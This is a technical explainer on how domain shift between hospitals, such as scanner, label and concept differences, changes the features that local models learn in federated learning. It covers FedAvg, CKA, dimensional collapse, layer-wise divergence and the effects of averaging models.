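# Domain shift between sites in federated learning and how it splits the features of local models

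## Federated training and the ways sites' data differ

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by several owners, without the data leaving its owner. A server sends each owner a copy of the model, the owners train their copies on their own records and send them back, and the server combines them. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) coined the name at Google for training on mobile phones. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2019) later separated the phone setting, with up to ten billion devices, from "cross-silo" training, which typically involves 2 to 100 organisations. Hospitals fall into the cross-silo setting. Privacy law makes it hard for them to pool patient records, and few have enough annotated images to train a good model alone. Papers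 usually call a participant a "client", but "site" is a plainer word for an institution.

In *Federated learning for medical imaging radiology*, ur Rehman, Lopez Pinaya and colleagues (2023) point out that even when images stay at each site, an attacker may infer information about the data from the model parameters that sites share. They regard federated learning as a way to govern data rather than a privacy technique.

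Hospitals also use scanners from different makers, stain tissue by different recipes and follow different protocols, so the same disease looks different from one hospital to the next. Researchers call this domain shift between sites. It changes the features each hospital's copy of the model learns, so the combined model may perform worse at some hospitals than at others.

### One round of FedAvg

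Most federated training uses, or modifies, the rule that McMahan and colleagues named federated averaging, FedAvg for short. Suppose $K$ hospitals want a shared model with parameters $w$ (all the adjustable numbers in the network). Hospital $k$ has $n_k$ labelled images, and together they have $n$. The goal is to make this quantity small:

$$F(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,F_k(w),\qquad F_k(w)=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{site }k}\ell(x_i,y_i;w)$$

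Here $\ell$ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction for image $x_i$ moves away from its label $y_i$, and $F_k$ is the average loss at hospital $k$. Because the weights are shares of the data, $F$ equals the average loss over all $n$ images. Pooled training, with every image in one place, would have the same target. In round $t$:

1. The server sends the current global model $w_t$ to every hospital.
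2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own images. It takes a small batch $b$, computes the gradient of the loss, and moves the parameters a little way downhill: $w \leftarrow w-\eta\nabla\ell(w;b)$, where $\eta$ sets the step length. It goes through its whole dataset $E$ times.
3. Each hospital sends back its local model $w_{t+1}^k$. The images stay where they are.
4. The server averages the local models, parameter by parameter: $w_{t+1}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}w_{t+1}^k$.

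When federated training runs on phones, the server picks a random fraction of them for each round, since most are switched off or busy. A few hospitals with permanent connections can all take part in every round.

The sites' weights in the average can be very uneven. *Federated Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification under Mixed Skew* (Leclercq, Bougleux and colleagues, 2026) uses FedISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs from six centres. The largest centre has 12,413 images and the smallest has 437, so their weights are about 53% and 2%. The largest centre also trains for longer in each round, since one pass over its images in batches of 64 takes 194 steps, compared with 7 at the smallest.

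If every hospital took a single gradient step using all its images, the differences between hospitals would not affect the optimisation. Each local model would be $w_t-\eta\nabla F_k(w_t)$, and their weighted average would be $w_t-\eta\nabla F(w_t)$, the same as a step of pooled training. Hospitals take many steps because sending models back and forth is slow. After the first step, each hospital computes its gradient at a different point, so the average no longer matches pooled training and the local models begin to move apart. Researchers call this client drift.

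### Layers and features

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the results to the next layer. In an image network, the first layer takes in pixel values. A layer's features are the numbers it outputs for a given image. Features in early layers tend to track edges and patches of brightness, and those in later layers track larger patterns that matter for the task.

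*Mitigating Domain Shift in Federated Learning via Intra- and Inter-Domain Prototypes* (Le, Tun and colleagues, 2025) splits the network in the usual way. The feature extractor $f$, which is every layer except the last, turns an image $x$ into a feature vector $h=f(x)$ with $d$ entries. The classifier $g$, which is the last layer, turns $h$ into one score per class, usually a weighted sum of the entries. If $d$ is 512 and there are eight diagnoses, the classifier has eight sets of 512 weights. Training fits the two parts to each other, so the seventh feature doesn't have to represent a particular property, such as a ragged border, as long as the classifier's weights suit the extractor's output.

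### How two hospitals' data can differ

Write $P_k(x,y)$ for the data distribution at site $k$, meaning how likely a case there is to have image $x$ and label $y$. It factors in two ways:

$$P_k(x,y)=P_k(y\mid x)\,P_k(x)=P_k(x\mid y)\,P_k(y)$$

$P_k(x)$ describes the images at hospital $k$, and $P_k(y)$ describes how common each diagnosis is there. $P_k(y\mid x)$ is the probability of each diagnosis given the image, and $P_k(x\mid y)$ describes how images with a given diagnosis look. Kairouz and colleagues classify the differences between sites by which of these factors changes.

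In feature shift, $P_k(x)$ differs between sites while $P_k(y\mid x)$ stays the same. One hospital's scans may be darker and have less contrast than another's, but the correct diagnosis for any given scan would be the same at both.

Label skew is a difference between sites in $P_k(y)$. In FedISIC, a single diagnosis accounts for 94.1% of the images at one centre and 34.0% at the largest. Another centre has images of only three of the eight diagnoses. Leclercq and colleagues attribute such differences to geography and each centre's specialism.

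Concept shift means $P_k(y\mid x)$ differs between sites, so the same image would get a different label elsewhere. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives the example of an international project in which centres use slightly different grading scales, or senior radiologists label the images at one centre and trainees label them at another.

Finally, sites' datasets differ in size, as with the 12,413 and 437 images. Two hospitals' data can follow the same distribution and still differ in size because one hospital sees more patients or started collecting earlier.

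Most of these differences can be created in isolation. In *Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics*, Brännvall (2026) creates label skew by giving vehicles to some clients and animals to others. For feature shift, all clients classify images as vehicles or animals, but some hold trucks and dogs while others hold cars and cats. For concept shift, some clients sort handwritten digits into odd and even, while others sort the same digits into small and large. Kairouz and colleagues argue that under pure feature shift, a single global model can in principle be right everywhere, because one rule maps images to labels. Under concept shift, the same input needs different answers at different sites, so each site may need its own model.

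Papers define feature shift differently. The survey *Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2023) uses the definition above. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *FedBN*, also include the case where $P_k(x\mid y)$ differs while $P(y)$ is the same, so each diagnosis is equally common at every site but looks different from site to site. Kairouz and colleagues list that case separately, as "same label, different features". Le and colleagues require only that $P_k(x)$ differ and $P_k(y)$ stay the same. In *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (2026), feature skew involves a varying relationship between features and labels, which is close to what others call concept shift. The term "concept shift" also varies in meaning. Li and colleagues use it for a differing $P_k(x\mid y)$, and Kairouz and colleagues use it for a differing $P_k(y\mid x)$.

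Bayes' rule gives $P_k(y\mid x)=P_k(x\mid y)P_k(y)/P_k(x)$. If the same tumour produces different pixel values at two hospitals where tumours are equally common, the same pixel values will generally imply different odds of a tumour. No single function of the image is then exactly right at both hospitals, unless the scanner can be identified from the image. Scanner differences are mostly of this sort, so the argument about one shared rule covers less of the hospital problem than it first appears to.

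### Where feature shift comes from

Castro and colleagues treat an image as an imperfect measurement of the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly. They use "acquisition shift" to mean a change in how anatomy is converted into pixels while the anatomy stays the same.

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is especially prone to domain shift because its signal intensities have no standard unit. According to *A linked independent component analysis framework for characterizing site-effect patterns*, MRI measurements depend on the scanner's maker and model, head coil, software version, pulse sequence, reconstruction procedure and timing settings. Magnet strength, measured in tesla (T), also matters. Scanners at 1.5 T and 3 T differ in tissue contrast, signal-to-noise ratio, and how much variations in tissue magnetism distort the image, according to *The efficacy of multisite MRI scanners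 for total brain volume measurements*.

Scanning the same people on several machines is the cleanest way to measure the scanner's own contribution. *A Comparative Study of Consistency on 1.5-T to 3.0-T Magnetic Resonance Imaging* compared images of 30 patients, each scanned on three machines, across 17 brain regions. Measurements differed in three regions between the two 3 T machines and in 12 across field strengths. *Cross-vendor reliability of functional and structural brain connectivity in a travelling cohort* compared scans of healthy people on a Siemens and a Philips scanner. The scanner accounted for 11.8% of the variance in functional connectivity (how closely activity in two brain regions rises and falls together) and 7.9% in structural connectivity. An earlier study across eight sites had found 2.5% for the functional measure. The 11.8% figure includes differences in head coils and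 scanning sequences as well as in the manufacturers' designs, but a hospital joining a federation brings all of these differences with it.

Other kinds of image have their own sources of shift. Computed tomography (CT) has a standard scale, the Hounsfield unit, but the choice of reconstruction filter still makes a scan sharper and noisier or smoother and blurrier. In pathology, the colour of a tissue image depends on the concentration of the dyes, the time the section spends in them, and the slide scanner. An X-ray digitised from film carries the film's grain and its uneven response to exposure, which a digital detector lacks. *RadEdit* (2023) also lists the patient's position and the markings on the image as sources of shift. Preprocessing can introduce a shift after the scan. For example, ur Rehman and colleagues describe a two-institution study of the pancreas in which one institution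 had resampled its CT scans to even spacing and cut off the lowest intensities.

That study also shows why feature shift seldom occurs alone. One institution's scans were taken to plan gastric surgery and the other's came from pancreatic patients, so the two datasets differed in their patients as well as in how the files were processed. Hospitals differ in equipment, patients and doctors all at once. Castro and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model trained on 3 T scans of mostly older patients, which a clinic wants to use with a 1.5 T scanner. The clinic's images differ in quality, its patients' brains differ because of age, and the mix of tumours differs too. Real datasets show similar combinations. In *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022), one set of skin images came from US clinics and the other from Australia and New Zealand, and the equipment,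 population and disease frequency all changed together. These causes are hard to separate afterwards. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), a change in how images look and a change in how common the disease is can shift a model's outputs in similar ways.

### The usual test beds

Few researchers have a federation of hospitals to experiment on. Most use public collections and let each source play the part of a site.

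| Test bed | Task | What each site is |
|---|---|---|
| Digit-Five | Recognise the digits 0 to 9 | One of five collections: MNIST (handwriting), MNIST-M (the same digits on coloured backgrounds), USPS (scanned post), SVHN (photographed house numbers), SynthDigits (computer-generated) |
| Office-Caltech10 | Recognise ten kinds of object | Amazon product pictures, a digital SLR camera, a webcam, or the Caltech-256 collection |
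| PACS | Recognise seven kinds of object | Photographs, art paintings, cartoons or sketches |
| DomainNet | Recognise objects; 345 classes, of which many papers use ten | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs or sketches |
| Prostate MRI | Outline the prostate | One of six clinical data sources |
| Retinal images | Outline the optic disc and cup | One of four collections of photographs of the back of the eye |
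| ABIDE I | Tell people with autism from controls by brain activity | One of four institutions: NYU, USM, UM or UCLA |
| Camelyon17 | Find breast cancer in lymph-node slides | One of five Dutch medical centres |
| FedISIC | Classify skin lesions into eight diagnoses | One of six centres |

The first four benchmarks use differences in art style or camera in place of differences between hospitals, which makes them easier to control. Li and colleagues chose five collections of digit images that share the same ten labels, and cut each to 7,438 training images so that differences in size would not affect the result. But a cartoon elephant and a photographed one differ far more in outline and texture than two scans of one brain do, and these benchmarks don't include differences in patient population. A method that does well on DomainNet has handled a large feature shift, of a kind no scanner produces,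 but few of the other ways sites can differ.

The medical datasets contain real differences between sources, and so a mixture of several kinds of shift. ABIDE I is unusual among them because the network receives no images. Li and colleagues represent each person as 5,995 connectivity values, so the differences between sites have already been through considerable processing before they reach the model.

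### A two-hospital example

As a simpler example, suppose two hospitals want to predict a true quantity $s$ in the patient, such as a tissue property, from a scanner reading $x$. The label is then $y=s$, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 among the patients of both hospitals. Hospital A's scanner records $s$ exactly, so $x=s$. Hospital B's scanner has twice the gain and a constant offset, so $x=2s+1$.

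The recorded values have mean 0 and variance 1 at hospital A, and mean 1 and variance 4 at hospital B. The two hospitals have the same $P(y)$ but different $P(x\mid y)$, so this is feature shift in the wider sense of Li and colleagues. It does not meet the narrower definition, because a reading of 1 corresponds to $s=1$ at A and $s=0$ at B.

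## How differences in data collection change the features inside each local model

At the start of a round, hospitals A and B receive the same global model, so until the first training step any difference in features comes from the scanners alone. Suppose $s$ follows a normal distribution, and one unit (a single output) in the first layer computes $h=\max(0,\,x-1)$. The unit outputs zero for readings $x$ up to 1, and its output rises with $x$ after that.

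The two hospitals have the same patients on average, and their models have the same weights. At hospital A the reading equals $s$, so the unit is active for about 16% of patients and its output averages 0.083. At hospital B, $x-1=2s$, so the unit is active for 50% of patients and its output averages 0.80.

The second layer takes only $h$ as input, not $x$. If one of its units computes $\max(0,\,h-0.5)$, it is active for 7% of patients at A and 40% at B, and its average outputs are 0.029 and 0.57. The ratio between the hospitals' averages was about 10 in the first layer and is about 20 here. The ratio can also shrink, since a unit that computes $\max(0,\,h+0.5)$ would average 0.58 and 1.30. But unless some layer happens to cancel the scanner difference, every later layer receives inputs whose distribution depends on the hospital.

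### How local training adapts to the scanner

Suppose the layer after $h$ is the last one, and both hospitals train it to predict $\hat y = vh+c$ with squared error loss, starting from $v=c=0$. The gradient for $v$ is $-2\,\mathbb{E}[hs]$, which is $-0.32$ at hospital A and $-2.0$ at hospital B, so the first step moves $v$ about six times as far at B. If the first layer stays fixed and training converges, A reaches $v=2.32$ and $c=-0.19$, while B reaches $v=0.73$ and $c=-0.59$. Both hospitals have the same distribution of labels, so their last layers differ only because they receive different inputs.

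Hospital B could instead correct the problem in the first layer, where it arises, by changing its unit from $\max(0,\,x-1)$ to $\max(0,\,0.5x-1.5)$. The unit then outputs $\max(0,\,s-1)$, which is what A's unit outputs for a patient with the same $s$. The first-layer weights now differ between the hospitals, but the features match and the last layer can be identical.

So at a given layer, local models can differ in their weights without differing in their features, and vice versa. Gradient descent adjusts all the layers at once, so a real local model usually mixes the two solutions. How the correction spreads over the layers has to be measured, which requires a way to compare the features of two networks.

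### Comparing features with CKA and linear probes

The usual tool is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks. The researcher runs the same $n$ images through both networks and records the outputs of one layer. $X$ is the first network's table, with a row per image and a column per feature, and $Y$ is the second network's. After subtracting each column's mean,

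$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator also equals a comparison between pairs of images: it is large when images that lie close together in one network's features also lie close together in the other's. CKA runs from 0 to 1.

For a small case, take four images for which the first network's two features are $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$.

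| Second network's features | Numerator | Denominator | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same two in the opposite order, both doubled | 128 | 128 | 1 |
| The same two, with only the first doubled | 80 | 93.3 | 0.86 |
| The first one only; the second is always 0 | 16 | 22.6 | 0.71 |

The order of the features and their overall scale don't affect the CKA score, because they make no real difference to a network. Kornblith and colleagues chose not to make the score ignore every reversible linear change, because it would then give the same result for any layer with at least as many features as there are test images. A CKA below 1 therefore doesn't prove that a network has lost information. In the second row, for example, the next layer could undo the doubling by halving one weight.

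Comparing the weights directly can mislead, though it would be simpler. Verhoog, Ünal and Caesar (2026) point out in *FedCKA* that parameters in the same position in two sites' networks may do different jobs. That argument is weaker for federated learning than for networks that start from separate random weights, since the server resets all the sites to shared weights every round. A better reason is that, in the scanner example, the first-layer weights had to differ for the features to agree.

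In linear probing, the researcher freezes the network and trains a single linear classifier on one layer's features to predict the label. High accuracy means that the features contain information about the label in a form the next layer can easily use. In the table, a probe would do equally well on the first two networks, and fail on the third if the label depended on the missing feature. A probe can also be trained to predict the site, in which case high accuracy means the features still contain information about the scanner.

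In *Eliminating Domain Bias for Federated Learning in Representation Space*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues applied a method related to linear probing to FedAvg. They estimated how many bits it takes to encode the labels, given a layer's features. Local training raised this number at every layer, so it made the features worse for the full set of classes. However, each site lacked some classes, so this is a result about label skew.

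Early layers stay close to the pixels, so images that look alike tend to get similar early features in any network, which can inflate CKA. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared the first layers of two networks that they had scrambled by adding random noise to every weight, and found a CKA of 0.99. A trained network and a fine-tuned version of it, which should be much more alike, scored 0.95. After they subtracted the similarity predicted by the input images, the scrambled pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. High CKA in early layers is therefore weak evidence that two sites have learned the same features.

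*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, documents that the score also depends on which images the researcher uses. In the two-hospital example, suppose B has corrected its first-layer unit for its own scanner. Each hospital's unit, on its own scans, then gives the same output for the same kind of patient. But CKA requires the same images for both networks, and on hospital B's scans the two units score only 0.67, so B appears to have diverged even though it has compensated perfectly for its scanner.

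### What label skew does to local models

The first detailed layer-by-layer measurements in federated learning used label skew. In *No Fear of Heterogeneity*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021) divided CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes, among ten sites with sharply different mixes of classes. They trained a seven-layer network with FedAvg for 100 rounds, making ten passes over the local data in each round, then used CKA to compare each layer between every pair of local models. Similarity fell with depth and was lowest at the classifier. At every layer, it was lower than in a run where all sites had the same mix.

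To test whether the classifier was responsible for the lost accuracy, they froze the trained feature extractor and retrained only the classifier, a single layer, on data pooled from all the sites. This recovered a good part of the loss, raising accuracy from 68.6% to 72.5% with mild skew and from 58.6% to 64.7% with the stronger skew used for the CKA measurements. One fiftieth of the data was enough for a clear gain. A real federation cannot pool its data, so the experiment is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it, but it is much better evidence than CKA alone.

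In later work on the same kind of data, *GC-Fed* (2025) similarly reports lower CKA between local and global models under uneven data than under even data, in a test with 200 sites, five of which trained in each round. But the result follows naturally from the setup. Under label skew, a photograph of a cat looks the same at every site, so little causes edge detectors to differ between sites. The classifier is the layer whose weights most directly reflect how often each class appears. Luo and colleagues offer much the same explanation, which gives no reason to expect the classifier to be the main problem when scanners differ and the classes don't.

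#### Lost feature dimensions

Local models can also use fewer of their features. Researchers measure this by computing the features of many images and finding the singular values of the features' covariance matrix. Each singular value is the variance of the features along one of a set of perpendicular directions. For the four images above, the first network has singular values of 1 and 1. The network that lost a feature has 1 and 0, so its features lie on a line even though it still outputs two numbers. Researchers call it dimensional collapse when many singular values shrink towards zero.

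In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Dimensional Collapse in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2022) split CIFAR-100 among ten sites at four levels of label skew. With no skew, almost all of the 100 largest singular values of the final features were above a small threshold, and the number above it fell steadily as skew increased. The local models showed the same trend as the global model, so the researchers concluded that the global model inherits the collapse from the local models.

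Their explanation uses a simplified network with no non-linear steps. In such a network, the growth of each direction in the features depends on the matrix

$$G=\sum_{c}\mu_c\,(e_c-\bar\gamma_c)\,\bar X_c^{\top}$$

where $\mu_c$ is the share of class $c$ in the site's data, $\bar X_c$ is the average image of that class, and $e_c-\bar\gamma_c$ is the average error of the predictions for it. Each class adds one term, and a single term can strengthen only one direction. If a site has almost no examples of most classes, most terms are close to zero, and only a few directions grow.

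The derivation needs some class shares near zero, so it doesn't cover hospitals with similar patients and different scanners. In *Domain-Skewed Federated Learning with Feature Decoupling and Calibration*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied that case using PACS, a benchmark of photographs and artwork, with similar class proportions at every site. They too found many singular values close to zero under FedAvg, which they attribute to each local model fitting the features of its own domain. This extends the earlier observation, but there is no comparable theory for it yet. Six directions are also enough to separate the seven classes in PACS, so some concentration would be expected even with pooled data. Their plot compares FedAvg with their proposed correction, so it doesn't show how much of the collapse the difference in style causes.

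### PLayer-FL's measurements

*PLayer-FL* (Elhussein, Pollet and Gürsoy, MLSys 2026) covers more kinds of data and network. The researchers gave every site the same initial model, trained each copy on its own site's data, and measured each layer after one epoch (one pass over the data) and again at the end of training. They repeated the final measurements for models trained with federated averaging. No models have been averaged after one epoch, so those results reflect only local training.

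They used three measurements:

- Gradient variance is how much the gradients of a layer's parameters differ from one another.
- The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues describes curvature, meaning how quickly the loss rises when the layer's weights move away from a good value.
- CKA gives the average similarity between each site's model and all the others.

The first two measures are divided by the number of parameters in the layer. Both were low in the early layers and rose sharply in the last ones, while CKA was high in the early layers and fell in the later ones. This pattern appeared after a single epoch and became more pronounced with further training. It held for convolutional networks on images, a small fully connected network on patient records, and transformers on text.

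Gradient variance and curvature are measured on one model at a time, so they can show that a layer is sensitive but not that two sites have moved it in different directions. Only CKA compares sites, and Cui and colleagues found that it overstates the similarity of early layers. Elhussein and colleagues use the boundary between early and late behaviour to decide which layers to share. In all four image networks, they place it at the last convolutional layer, just before the fully connected ones, so the difference between layer types could contribute to what looks like an effect of depth.

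How the sites came about matters even more for a reader interested in scanners:

| Data | What separates the sites | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, EMNIST and CIFAR-10 (small images) | An artificial split that gives sites different class mixes | Label skew |
| ISIC-2019 (skin lesions, four diagnoses) | Hospital | Feature shift mixed with label skew |
| Heart disease (tables of patient data) | Hospital | Mixed; no images |
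| Sent-140 (tweets, positive or negative) | The person tweeting | Mixed; writing style and mood both vary |
| MIMIC-III (admission notes, prediction of death) | The patient's admitting diagnosis | Mixed; the notes and probably the death rates differ |

No dataset has feature shift alone. ISIC-2019 comes closest to the problem of differing equipment, but its label skew means it can't show whether cameras or case mix made the later layers differ. We can conclude only that, in several realistic mixtures of shifts, early layers look alike across local models and late layers don't.

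### Do later layers diverge most?

A CKA score at layer seven reflects the combined effect of layers one to seven. If two sites' first layers treat an image differently, the difference carries forward, and layer seven may get a low score even when its weights are the same at both sites. To isolate one layer, a researcher would have to feed the same features into each site's copy of it and compare the outputs, or replace that layer alone and measure the change in accuracy. Luo and colleagues replaced the classifier alone, which is why their conclusion holds up for label skew. The CKA curves alone don't show where the divergence begins, either in their study or in that of Elhussein and colleagues.

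For scanner differences, experiments that change chosen layers suggest that the early layers matter most instead. These experiments use ordinary fine-tuning, where a model from one site trains further on data from another, but a hospital similarly trains the global model further on its own data each round. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) tuned different blocks of layers on seven real datasets and found the best block depended on the type of shift. For corrupted images, tuning only the first few layers worked best.

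Results on brain scans are similar. *First U-Net Layers Contain More Domain Specific Information Than The Last Ones* (2020) trained U-Nets to separate the brain from the rest of the head in MRI scans from six domains. A U-Net is a network that shrinks an image in its first half (the encoder) and restores its resolution in the second half. When a trained U-Net was applied to another domain, its surface Dice score, which measures how well the predicted outline follows the true one, could fall from between 0.85 and 0.89 to as little as 0.09. Tuning the first layers worked better than tuning the last layers in almost every setup, and better than tuning the whole network when labelled scans were very scarce.

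In *Anatomy of Domain Shift Impact on U-Net Layers in MRI Segmentation*, Zakazov, Shirokikh and colleagues (2021) then used training to select which layers to tune. They kept a frozen and a trainable copy of every block, and a small additional network selected one of the two for each block. Over 25 pairs of domains, it tended to select encoder blocks for tuning, especially with few labelled scans, though not exactly the first ones. They suggest that the older advice to retrain the last layers came from transferring networks between tasks, such as from one set of objects to another, where the relevant patterns do change. By contrast, brain scans from two hospitals show the same anatomy with different intensities.

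These studies identify the layers that are most useful to change. Ordinary local training, which can change every layer, may still make much of the change in other layers, as it did in the two-hospital example when the first layer stayed fixed.

A network's response to another scanner can also be measured without further training. Wilm, Ammeling and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking U-net Skip Connections for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, ran synthetic microscope images with altered brightness, contrast and saturation through a trained U-Net. At each layer, they compared the feature distributions for altered and unaltered images using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance was larger in early layers than in deep ones.

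In a plain chain of layers with fixed weights, the Hellinger distance between a layer's complete outputs can't exceed the distance between its inputs, because applying the same function to two distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart. In the two-hospital example, this distance is 0.39 for the scanner readings and 0.36 after the first unit. Averages can still move further apart in relative terms, as they did in the second layer, and distance estimates that take features one at a time can also rise with depth.

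In a U-Net, however, skip connections copy early features directly to late layers, and scanner differences go with them. When Wilm and colleagues removed these connections one after another, the deeper layers became less sensitive to the shift. On clinical images, including the same tissue slides digitised by several scanners, removing only the uppermost connection improved segmentation by up to 10% on the training scanner and 13% on the others. *FedRD* (2026) argues that site-specific features sit in early layers, but its evidence, pictures of the image patches that activate each filter most strongly, is suggestive at best.

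These results are compatible with falling CKA because the two measure different things. The gap between one model's feature distributions for two scanners is largest in the early layers, while CKA between two local models on the same images is lowest in the late layers. The claim that later layers diverge most is well supported for classifiers under label skew. Under feature shift, differences accumulate in the later layers, but the evidence suggests they start in the early and middle layers.

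The feature extractor and the classifier also affect each other during training. Zhou, Zhang and Tsang (2022), in *FedFA*, tracked both under feature shift, with ten sites holding different collections of digits, and under label skew. At the end of each round they fed the same samples to all the local models, then measured the distance between the sites' average features for each class and the similarity of their classifier updates. The sites' features and classifier updates diverged together. The researchers attribute this to a feedback loop in which a site's shifted features pull its classifier towards them, and the altered classifier then pushes the extractor further in the same direction. As training converged, the divergence eased slightly under label skew but got worse under feature shift, even though the models were trained with MOON, a method designed to keep local features close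 to the global model's.

The driving study by Verhoog and colleagues is the clearest exception to the idea that the last layer changes most. Its five sites are combinations of city, time of day and weather, such as Boston in daytime rain and clear Singapore at night, and its network locates objects from camera images and laser scans. After each round of local training, the researchers use CKA to compare each layer of the local model with the same layer of the previous global model, on ten of the site's own samples. Layers that score below a threshold stay at the site. Normalisation layers stayed at the site most consistently, along with deeper layers of the feature extractor and the attention layers that combine the camera and laser data. The task head, which turns features into object classes and positions, remained mostly shared.

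Verhoog and colleagues run each sample through both complete models, so each layer's score also includes differences inherited from earlier layers. This makes the result for the head more striking, because the head comes after all the layers that changed. The sites also had label skew, with scenes in Singapore containing on average three times as many motorcycles as those in Boston. The study covers only one network and one dataset, and the smallest site had only 13 training scenes.

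## What averaging the local models does to their features

The server's average of the local models can perform worse than every model that went into it. A network applies its layers one after another, which multiplies their weights, and the average of products generally differs from the product of averages.

Suppose each layer of a two-layer network multiplies its input by one number. Local training sets the first and second weights to 2 and 0.5 at site A, and to 0.5 and 2 at site B. Both networks output $x$ for an input of $x$. The averaged weight is 1.25 in each layer, so the global model outputs $1.25\times1.25\,x=1.5625x$. With three such pairs of layers in a row, both sites' networks still output $x$, but the averaged network outputs about $3.8x$.

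If site A's weights are $a_1,a_2$ and site B's are $b_1,b_2$, the averaged network multiplies its input by

$$\frac{a_1+b_1}{2}\cdot\frac{a_2+b_2}{2}=\frac{a_1a_2+b_1b_2}{2}-\frac{(a_1-b_1)(a_2-b_2)}{4}$$

The first fraction on the right is the average of the two sites' outputs, so the second is the error that averaging the weights introduces. This error is zero if the sites agree on either layer, and it shrinks quickly as the models get closer together. If the sites had reached 1.1 and 1/1.1 instead of 2 and 0.5, the averaged model would be off by 0.9% instead of 56%.

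Scanner differences also mean that the sites may need different weights to compute the same feature. In the two-hospital example, suppose B has corrected for its scanner in the first layer, so its unit computes $\max(0,\,0.5x-1.5)$ while A's still computes $\max(0,\,x-1)$. The features and last layers then match, and each local model has a mean squared error of 0.63 on its own patients. (Always predicting the average patient would give 1.) If the hospitals have equal numbers of images, the averaged unit computes $\max(0,\,0.75x-1.25)$. It is active for 5% of patients at A and 37% at B, whereas each local unit was active for 16%. The last layer is unchanged but now receives the wrong input at both hospitals, so the error rises to 0.90 at A and 1.57 at B.

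Averaging does more damage when the models are less similar. *REPAIR* (2022) covers a harsh case, averaging two separately trained networks after reordering one network's units to match the other's. With 35-layer networks trained on handwritten digits, the variance of the averaged network's activations fell with depth to nearly zero, so the last layers gave almost the same output for every image. As a rough illustration, if matching units have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, their average keeps 90% of the variance. Losing a tenth at every layer would leave 2.5% after 35 layers.

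*PopulAtion Parameter Averaging (PAPA)* (2023) describes a much milder case, in which several networks train on the same dataset and stay close enough to average often. Averaging generally improved accuracy there, and reordering units gave no benefit, which the researchers attribute to the frequent averaging. FedAvg falls between these cases, since all sites start each round from the same weights but then take many steps on different data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking the Potential of Federated Learning for Deeper Models*, found that deeper networks lost a lot of accuracy in federated training even when all sites' data followed the same distribution. They attribute this to differences between local models that accumulate from layer to layer.

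### Features before and after averaging

*The Other Side of the Coin* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how averaging affects features at each layer under feature shift. Each site held 500 training images from one visual domain of Digit-Five, PACS or DomainNet, with DomainNet cut to ten classes. Because the sites had the same number of images, they had equal weight in the average. The networks included a small convolutional network, VGG13, ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers, and a vision transformer. They trained from random starting weights with FedAvg for 50 rounds of ten local epochs. The researchers ran each experiment three times.

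Every second round, the researchers passed each site's images through its local model and the averaged model, and compared the features at each layer. On all three datasets and all the architectures, the averaged model was less accurate on a site's own data than the local model had been just before averaging. The drop occurred on both training and test images and recurred throughout training. Further local training reverses it, but this takes up part of the next round.

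One of their measurements is the within-class variance, which describes how widely the features of images in the same class are spread. For a layer with feature vectors $z_i$, class averages $\mu_c$ and overall average $\mu$, the normalised version is

$$\bar\sigma_W=\frac{\sum_i\lVert z_i-\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert z_i-\mu\rVert^2}$$

where $c(i)$ is the class of image $i$. The normalised between-class variance describes how far apart the class averages are. When the classes are equally large, it equals $1-\bar\sigma_W$, so the two measurements are then one finding rather than two. For example, suppose a single feature has values 1 and 3 for two cats and 7 and 9 for two dogs. The within-class variance is 0.1 and the between-class variance is 0.9. If averaging changes the values to 2 and 6 for the cats and 4 and 8 for the dogs, they become 0.8 and 0.2.

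Feature-parameter alignment measures how closely the directions spanned by the class averages of a layer's features match the directions to which the next layer responds most strongly. It is the average cosine of the angles between these two sets of directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. If cats and dogs differ only in the first of two features, a next layer that uses only that feature has an alignment of 1, and one that weights both features equally has 0.71.

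Before averaging, much as in ordinary training, within-class variance fell with depth and over the rounds, and the classes moved apart. After averaging, within-class variance rose and between-class variance fell, with larger relative changes in deeper layers. The alignment between features and weights also dropped, most of all between the last features and the classifier. The classifier therefore received more scattered features that its weights suited less well.

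The researchers also measured the stable rank of each class's features, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared one. It is close to 1 when the features vary mostly along one direction. Averaging tended to lower it, so averaging, as well as local training, may cause some of the loss of feature dimensions described earlier.

The results are plots rather than tables. The relative change is the absolute difference between the values before and after averaging, divided by their sum. A rise in within-class variance from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as 33%, and a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 as 8%. Deep layers start with the lowest within-class variance, so the same absolute rise gives a larger relative change there.

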